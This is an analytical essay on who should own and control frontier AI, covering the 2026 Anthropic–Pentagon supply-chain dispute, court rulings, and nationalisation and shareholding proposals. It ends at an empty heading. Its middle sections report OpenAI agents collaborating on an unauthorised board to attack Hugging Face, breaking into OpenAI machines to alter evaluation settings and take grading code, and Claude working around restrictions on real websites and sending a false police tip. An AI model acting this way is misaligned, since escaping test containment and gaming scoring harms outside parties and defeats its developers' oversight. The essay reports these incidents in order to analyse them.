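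Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which will make it harder for the company to withhold a profitable model. OpenAI began as a nonprofit partly to avoid this conflict. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping the nonprofit in control, quotes Altman's explanation from 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Parliament addressed the same problem in 1833 by letting the East India Company govern or trade, but not both. AI companies are unlikely to accept a similar rule, because they need revenue from sales to pay for their computers.

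A more worrying objection concerns who controls the company. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out this objection for a scenario in which AI improves so fast that the first company to build AI as capable as people could dominate everyone else. By default, the system would ultimately obey either the chief executive or the company's normal governance. If it obeyed the chief executive, one person would have almost unlimited power. Under normal governance, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the AI was strong enough. Even if the board held firm, power would rest with the largest shareholders, a small part of society. Company governance was not designed for political power and has never been tested in that role.

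Forethought's scenario is speculative, and Forethought expects a government to step in before a private company gets that far. But part of the argument applies to ordinary companies now. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Atal and colleagues add that many technology firms have two classes of shares, which keep the founder in control however many outsiders invest.

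Delegating custody with conditions would answer some of these objections. American bank regulators can remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct, and a licence for frontier AI could include the same power. It could also require several people to approve any change to whom a model obeys, with an outside assessor watching. These conditions would make the company answerable to a body whose leaders the public can replace, though they would not give the public a vote. They work only if somebody imposes them early. The East India Company already had an army and a province when Parliament first imposed serious conditions on it.

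The other reply is that private custody protects people from their own government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons because it was a separate company. If the government had owned the models, nobody outside it could have refused. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also warns against power concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. Forethought would prefer a government project to a private one, but it shares part of this worry, so it wants several democracies to run the project together in case one turns authoritarian.

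I find this reply fairly strong against the idea that a single government should hold everything, but weaker as a case for existing companies. A company that can refuse an abusive request can also refuse a reasonable one, and voters can't replace its management. Its refusals would carry more weight if it had published its terms in advance and applied them equally to every government. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, visits prisoners on both sides of a war. Anthropic, by contrast, does not sell its models to Chinese-owned companies, so the Chinese government is unlikely to see it as a custodian for everyone.

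## How an AI company can lose its standing

No charter or treaty makes an AI company a custodian, so nobody can formally dismiss it from the role. Its standing depends on acceptance by several groups, which can withdraw their acceptance for different reasons. A government may stop trusting the company as a supplier, a court or regulator may find it at fault, and the public or other companies may prefer not to rely on it. Anthropic and OpenAI between them faced at least the beginnings of all three in 2026.

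### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. Its investigators had already vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and the department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security, since March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought.

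Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit, because it could not see what the military typed or change a model once the military had installed it.

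In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

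The department also had a reasonable worry that military planners would discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier disagreed with them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officers who needed an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company for permission.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the government would be calling the company too dangerous to use or forcing it to supply a model considered essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

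At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. Within days the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had stopped using Claude.

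Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different law. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft of the contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

One of the laws covers only the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to purchasing across the federal government. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 9 March the company sued in San Francisco over the first designation and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington over the second.

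In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon-only law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Officials first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into military computers. By August they had largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that they did not trust Anthropic, partly because of its conduct in the press.

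Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Lin also found that the government had wrongly denied Anthropic a hearing before acting. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

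Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the Washington case, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin had left it free to do. It is a weaker reason to tell a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude for its payroll.

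The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

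### What the appeals judges disagreed about

The 2018 law's definition is broader than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. It does not include the word "adversary".

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic does manipulate Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

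Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives more of the majority's reasoning. The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir, a military contractor, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference because the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why.

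Anthropic had also argued that it cannot access a model the military has already installed. Katsas answered that the military will want newer versions, and that Anthropic can change the model's behaviour each time it trains one. A narrower remedy would have meant examining every contractor's use of Claude, he reasoned, so Hegseth could choose a clean break. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

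Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the definition lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, so she concluded that the law did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of terms the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and becoming a national security threat. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

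The majority's reading is easier to defend on the phrase "any person" than on the word "manipulate". A soldier whose software stops working faces the same problem whether the supplier was malicious or principled. But if training a model to follow openly stated rules counts as manipulation, every AI developer manipulates every model, and the definition no longer separates risky suppliers from safe ones. The government could then apply the label to any supplier it had fallen out with. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

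The evidence of past refusals also looks weaker in Lin's account. She described one incident from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model with its standard filters, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation abroad.

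The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of two laws, and the appeals court did not disagree with Lin's reading of the law in her case. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

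### What a lost customer costs

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with the government and contractors.

The damage nevertheless spread well beyond the Pentagon. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted Anthropic after the February announcements. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted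 in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

A government that stops trusting an AI company can lead other companies to drop it too. A defence contractor could drop Anthropic without thinking it is dangerous, because the contractor fears that some work done with Claude will later disqualify it from a military contract and may not want to pay lawyers to find out.

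But the government never fully withdrew its trust. After Lin's first order in March, officials reportedly let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possibly collaborating on the new Mythos model. Press reports cited in Lin's ruling said that NASA and the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. Lin observed that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

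The dispute also raised Anthropic's standing with some people. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting it in Washington. Some of them may have cared more about the limits of presidential power than about Anthropic. Still, people who worry about surveillance probably trusted the company more because of the refusal that led Hegseth to distrust it.

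Anthropic could regain what it lost at the Pentagon if the full court overturned the designation, a later defense secretary dropped it, or the two sides finally agreed on a contract. A contract would be the quickest way, but if Anthropic gave up the two limits to get one, it would lose standing with those who had supported it for keeping them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody doubted that something had gone wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

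METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' goals, but less so about OpenAI's control over the agents. An evaluation is supposed to show what a model can do before the company gives it access to the outside world, but this one harmed another company that had never agreed to take part.

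On 19 July five agents also got into OpenAI's own computers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), they built on other agents' work to run commands on its research machines, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI still had possession of its models throughout, since it owned the weights and decided when to run them, but for a time it lost part of its control over what they did.

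OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused some training for two weeks and, that November, let in outside assessors. These steps may make another break-in less likely, but OpenAI chose both itself.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable is likely to matter a great deal. OpenAI can argue that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack on a message board before, and California can answer that the purpose of an isolated test was to contain such agents.

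The lawsuit is only a few weeks old, and no court has found OpenAI at fault. If California wins, OpenAI might have to pay money or change how it tests its models. A court could also supervise the company for years, which would limit its freedom to decide how to use its own technology. But OpenAI could pay a judgment, comply with an order, and then point to its record of compliance. This gives it a clearer way to regain its standing than Anthropic has with the Pentagon, because Anthropic has to satisfy officials who may simply dislike it.

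Regulators can impose and lift restrictions faster than courts can. The Commerce Department lifted its June export order on Anthropic after 18 days, in exchange for promises. While the order was in force, Anthropic kept its best models but was not free to sell them.

### Failures that a company reports itself

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosing failures of its own. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

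In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The complaint was about disclosure as much as about the tip. An outside body can forgive one piece of spam, but it cannot protect itself against a company's mistakes if it doesn't hear about them until the autumn. However, Anthropic's report gave critics material they would not otherwise have had. A company that investigates itself thoroughly will seem worse, for a while, than one that doesn't. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because rivals have to disclose their failures too, although a company can still avoid disclosing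 failures by not looking for them.

The two companies' failures also differed in scale. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on one company, while Anthropic described scattered actions with little effect. In both cases, though, the developer's tests reached real systems whose owners had not consented. Whether such a company can be trusted as a custodian depends partly on how quickly it notices when its models reach systems outside a test, as well as how well it guards its weights against theft.

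### Whom the public trusts

Many Americans lack confidence in both companies and the government on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. It found that 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

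The three-point difference is too small to show that Americans prefer companies. The questions were also about different jobs, and a person may think that both the regulators and the companies they regulate are doing badly. Pew's results mainly suggest that the government does not automatically gain the public's trust when a company loses it.

Americans' answers about businesses in general were slightly more hopeful. In May 2025, Gallup and Bentley University asked about 3,000 American adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. About 31 per cent answered "a lot" or "some", up from 21 per cent two years earlier. The question covered all businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the result is weak evidence of how much people trust the few companies that build frontier models.

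Pew also surveyed 28,333 adults in 25 countries in the first months of 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The European Union has the fewest leading models of the three. People abroad may more readily trust a regulator that has less to gain from the technology, though many may have given their general opinion of each power.

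All these surveys took place before the events of 2026. An AP-NORC poll that October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This doesn't show whom they would put in charge of it, but it suggests that a company releasing a new model every few months will need to persuade them that it is a careful custodian.

The public has limited power over an AI company it distrusts. People can cancel subscriptions or vote for politicians who promise stricter laws, but more than a billion people now use AI, so distrust has not kept everyone away. A company can regain public trust through years of good conduct, but no court or official can certify that it has done so.

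### A status that no one can revoke

The recognised nuclear powers' standing is much harder to lose. Their status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a nuclear test before 1967, which later conduct cannot change, and the treaty has no procedure for revoking that status for misconduct.

The other members could not easily add such a procedure. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states. Russia, for example, could veto an amendment removing it from the five. An amendment also binds only those states that ratify it.

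Russia kept all its nuclear weapons and its status as one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, and President Putin put his nuclear forces on alert. At the treaty's review conference that August, Russia blocked the final document because it objected to passages about Ukraine's nuclear plants. Other governments condemned Russia, and some had already imposed severe sanctions.

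The nuclear powers' legal status is secure even when few people respect them, but an AI company has to keep earning acceptance. Hegseth could end Anthropic's position as a Pentagon supplier with a letter, and Commerce could stop its sales with another. The company can also recover within weeks, as it did in June, because its standing depends on decisions that officials can change.

A state can, however, give up possession of nuclear weapons without any finding that it behaved badly. Ukraine had well over a thousand Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996, in return for money, fuel and security assurances.

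### Whether a company that lost standing lost its models

No AI company lost possession of a frontier model because of the disputes of 2026. Anthropic kept Claude's weights after the Pentagon designated the company a risk, after Commerce restricted its exports and after it reported its models' behaviour on government websites. OpenAI kept its models after the attack on Hugging Face, and both companies went on to train stronger ones.

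The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as an unfit supplier left the company in charge of Claude and meant the government would hold fewer copies of it. The military had been running its own copies on systems that Anthropic could not enter, alter or shut down. When Hegseth ordered the department to remove the company's products, the government began to give up those copies, while Anthropic still had the originals.

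A sovereign state can go further and take over a company's role. When the British Crown took India from the East India Company, it had officials and soldiers ready to govern in the Company's place. Nothing in the Pentagon dispute came close to such a takeover. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide a service without restrictions, but even then Anthropic's own engineers would have had to train the next model.

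## Proposals to change who owns or holds frontier AI

After the disputes of 2026, each frontier model was still with the company that built it, and some people thought that was the problem. The weekend after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) Open Forum's *Gods and demons* quoted the post and predicted some cynicism about it, because OpenAI had just signed its own defence contract.

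Proposals for change range from a state takeover to selling shares to anyone in the world. Most would transfer only some parts of custody. Even taking half of a company's shares, for example, could leave the model weights where they are.

### A takeover and a government-run project

Under full nationalisation, the state would own the leading AI companies, or at least their models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers this very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them without payment would face fierce legal and political opposition. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index, and much of that value rests on hopes for AI, so a seizure could also damage the whole stock market.

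The legal form of a takeover would also affect how easily foreign victims of an accident could hold the state responsible. This would be about as hard as before if the state bought all the shares, but if it moved the weights and the engineers into a government department, the accident would count as the state's own act.

A government could also take charge of development without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a single American project under direct government control, without saying whether it would be a good idea. The President might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to direct the best chips to the project, which would leave other developers with too little computing power to train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders, much as DuPont did at Hanford, but work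 on what the government chose. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act's reach is contested, especially without approval from Congress and the courts.

Such a project would have no regulator above it, so most of the proposal is about how it could restrain itself. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject the training of each new model. Work would stop at fixed checkpoints until the staff had made the case that continuing was safe, and engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

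A board like this would be valuable if it lasted, but a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons did not. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission legal custody of the bombs in 1946, and presidents transferred them to the armed forces over the next two decades. A board that could keep a president from gaining a decisive lead over China would face at least as much pressure to give up control.

### Control without ownership

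A government can add controls over AI companies one at a time as its fears about security grow, without changing who owns them, so it may never need to decide on a takeover. Some researchers call this soft nationalisation. The early steps might be compulsory reports and inspectors inside the laboratories. Later ones might be security clearances for researchers, official approval before each large training run and a government list of permitted customers.

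The defence industry illustrates how much control a government can have over companies it does not own. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government typically owns no part of companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Yet it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, controls what they may share with foreigners, and stations its own employees in their factories. An AI company in that position would still own its model and hold the weights, but it would have little freedom to decide on the most dangerous uses.

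The comparison with defence contractors fits AI companies imperfectly, because they have many other customers. Lockheed could hardly survive without the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in 2026 and went on to release stronger models. The government would therefore have less influence over AI companies as a buyer, and would have to rely more on licences and orders.

Gradual control is the most likely of these arrangements because it costs little and a later government can undo it. Its drawback is that nobody ever has to defend the total amount of control. Each step can pass as ordinary regulation or an emergency measure, so officials could end up deciding most of what a company does with its models without Congress ever voting on whether they should.

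### Sharing with allies or with investors

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. It would be based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get tiered access. The partners would first agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then build one large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would scale up and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects.

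The computers would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the US government would probably make the main decisions. Allies could object or leave. They have some leverage, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the best chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. Belfield admits that the threat to leave has limits, since America's East Asian allies depend on the United States for protection against China.

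A right to be consulted would be an improvement for governments that lost Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, but it is much less than a veto. The same paper describes how chipmakers could provide a veto by building chips that start a frontier training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. If Japan's signature were required, for example, Japan could stop a run in Texas.

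Bostrom would leave the companies private and open them to investors from every country, including China. Each would operate under the laws of its host country, which could still block a product or halt development. In return, the host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks wealthy and powerful people around the world would defend a company they partly owned. He also thinks present arrangements are fairly close to this model, so its main use may be as an argument against moving towards nationalisation.

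It is much easier to give everyone a share of a frontier AI company's profits than a say in its decisions. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company issues a million shares of the first class, 100,000 of the second and 1,000 of the third. Each class then has a million votes, so the holders of the third class have a third of the votes while owning less than 0.1% of the company. If the founders hold those shares, a saver in Nairobi who buys a few first-class shares gets a share of the profits but very little say in decisions.

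Bostrom also describes a way to let foreign governments shut down the data centres. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signals. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four signals, it would take six countries to shut them down. This is meant to discourage the host country from seizing the company. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to this. In the nearest nuclear precedent, America needed Britain's consent to use an atomic bomb, but Britain held that right in full for less than three years.

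| Arrangement | Owns the model | Holds the weights | Decides on use | Can stop it | Answers to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state | A department or a state company | The government | The government | The state, at least if a department runs the model |
| Government-directed project | The companies or the state, depending on the contracts | The project, at guarded sites | The project's leaders, with a board's approval | The president, the board and perhaps the engineers | The state, for work it directs |
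| Soft nationalisation | The company | The company, under state security rules | The company, within limits that officials set | The company and the government | The company, and increasingly the state |
| Allied partnership | The partners, as they agree among themselves | The project, at sites in the United States | Mainly the US government | The US government; allies can withdraw money and supplies | Mainly the United States, with its partners |
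| Open global investment | Shareholders in many countries | The company, perhaps in several countries | The company's board, within the host's laws | The board and the host government | The company, and the host for its supervision |

In every row, the host government can stop the model. The rows differ most in who can decide to use it and whether anyone outside that government can say no.

### The shareholdings proposed in 2026

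In the summer of 2026, politicians in Washington considered a simpler idea, that the public should own shares in AI companies. On 5 June, a week before his administration shut down Anthropic's newest models, President Trump told reporters about "concepts" in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had been discussing this with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns to American households. OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April.

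Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). 杨 reports in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* that the bill would apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million and give the government equal representation on their boards, with the power to block decisions that harm the public. An independent commission would manage the resulting sovereign wealth fund, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). The fund would start at around $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 a year.

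Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics, and that people were surprised. He had a point about money, but the two ideas have little in common on control. A government with half the seats on a company's board could block a release it considered dangerous, but could not force one through if the other half united against it. The company's staff would still hold the weights.

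At the start of July, the press reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) explains the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who shares in the profits. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted the other leading companies to give 5 per cent too. A few days later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

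In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He added that the government had made about $60 billion from its 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

### What 5 per cent would buy

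Sanders's figures imply that half of the largest companies is worth $7 trillion, so a 5 per cent holding would be worth $700 billion. At the same rate of payment, each American would get about $100 a year instead of $1,000. If only OpenAI contributed, the sum would be far smaller, and a company still spending heavily on data centres may pay no dividend for years.

With ordinary shares, the government would also get 5% of the votes, too few to pass or block anything alone. Those votes would count for even less at OpenAI, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors under the company's 2025 restructuring.

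Shareholders can also ask to see certain company records if they have a proper purpose, under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public mission. Investors who own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue if the directors fail to do so, and the government would own enough to qualify. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and judges usually defer to directors.

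None of this would let officials copy the weights, read the results of safety tests, choose customers, delay a release or halt a training run. If OpenAI planned to release a model that the government thought unsafe, the government's shares would let it do little more than object. It could also do what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, but that was a regulatory action that required no shares.

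The government's control over a company depends far more on the special rights it holds than on the size of its stake. When the US government took its stake in Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. That year it also got a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over releases would give the government more control than 5 per cent, or even 40 per cent, of the company's ordinary shares.

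A holding could even make the government a worse supervisor. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between regulating a company and profiting from it. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and an order that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. The federal budget could easily absorb that, but a president who boasts about the gains on Intel may not want to explain a loss on OpenAI, so the greater danger is political. If the government held shares in only one company, the others would also suspect favouritism whenever it restricted them.

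### For and against public ownership

People on both sides criticized the idea of government shareholdings. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government stakes in private companies after calling Democrats socialists. Others thought that stakes did not go nearly far enough.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the state to nationalize the companies. He argues that a few extremely rich people control a weapon of mass destruction, and that everyone else's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on what they do with it. He mentions an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and he finds it nihilistic that people with such beliefs keep building AI. Outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are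 sincere or meant to raise the share price, he says, because they can't see into the laboratories. He also objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would step in only if a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout, since France paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners of the AI companies should get nothing. He considers this a question of sovereignty and thinks the Defense Production Act could be used to do it.

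The law makes Ackerman's proposal for a takeover without compensation very hard to carry out, though this does not refute his case for public ownership. The Act once let the President requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. A takeover would therefore almost certainly need a new law and a great deal of money.

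*Gods and demons* argues more moderately for a larger public role. Companies exist to sell products and reward investors, whereas a democratic state exists to serve all its people and has to answer to them. The article says the present division of labour works for most products but expresses doubt that it will work for a technology that could improve itself, because a small lead might then grow until no competitor could catch up.

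Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He counts government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation and opposes them along with "hard" nationalisation, because they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that people learn which ideas work when many firms can try them. If the government owned part of the industry, he says, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical methods to develop. Thierer also fears for free speech, since AI systems handle information. He would address the risks with broad taxes and general regulations.

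Thierer's worry about innovation is reasonable, although the Manhattan Project, which was state-run and secret, built a working bomb in about three years. But that project had one clear goal, and a test could show whether it had succeeded. Frontier AI has thousands of uses, and customers discover many of them. A state project might match private companies at training one very powerful model but be much worse at making it useful to a hospital or a small business. Belfield's example, the F-35, is also discouraging because the program became notorious for delays and overspending.

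Governments have an advantage in security. To keep out the best foreign spies, a laboratory might have to vet its employees' finances and family ties, restrict their travel and make them work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to do this unless the government requires it of their rivals too, because it would slow research and drive people away. Some measures, such as excluding foreign citizens, could be illegal discrimination if a company adopted them without a government order. But the government can impose security rules on private companies, as it does on defence contractors, so security is a better argument for soft nationalisation than for government ownership.

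The effect of a single project on safety is harder to judge. It would not have to rush out a model to keep up with a competitor, and it could use a lead to do more testing. But it would have only one set of managers, and if they were wrong, there would be no second laboratory to show it. Secrecy makes this problem worse. Belfield blames it for several Cold War panics, including the "missile gap", when Americans believed they were far behind the Soviet Union but were in fact ahead. Ackerman complains that the public can't see into the laboratories, but it could see even less of a classified project.

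### What rivals would fear, and who would be in charge

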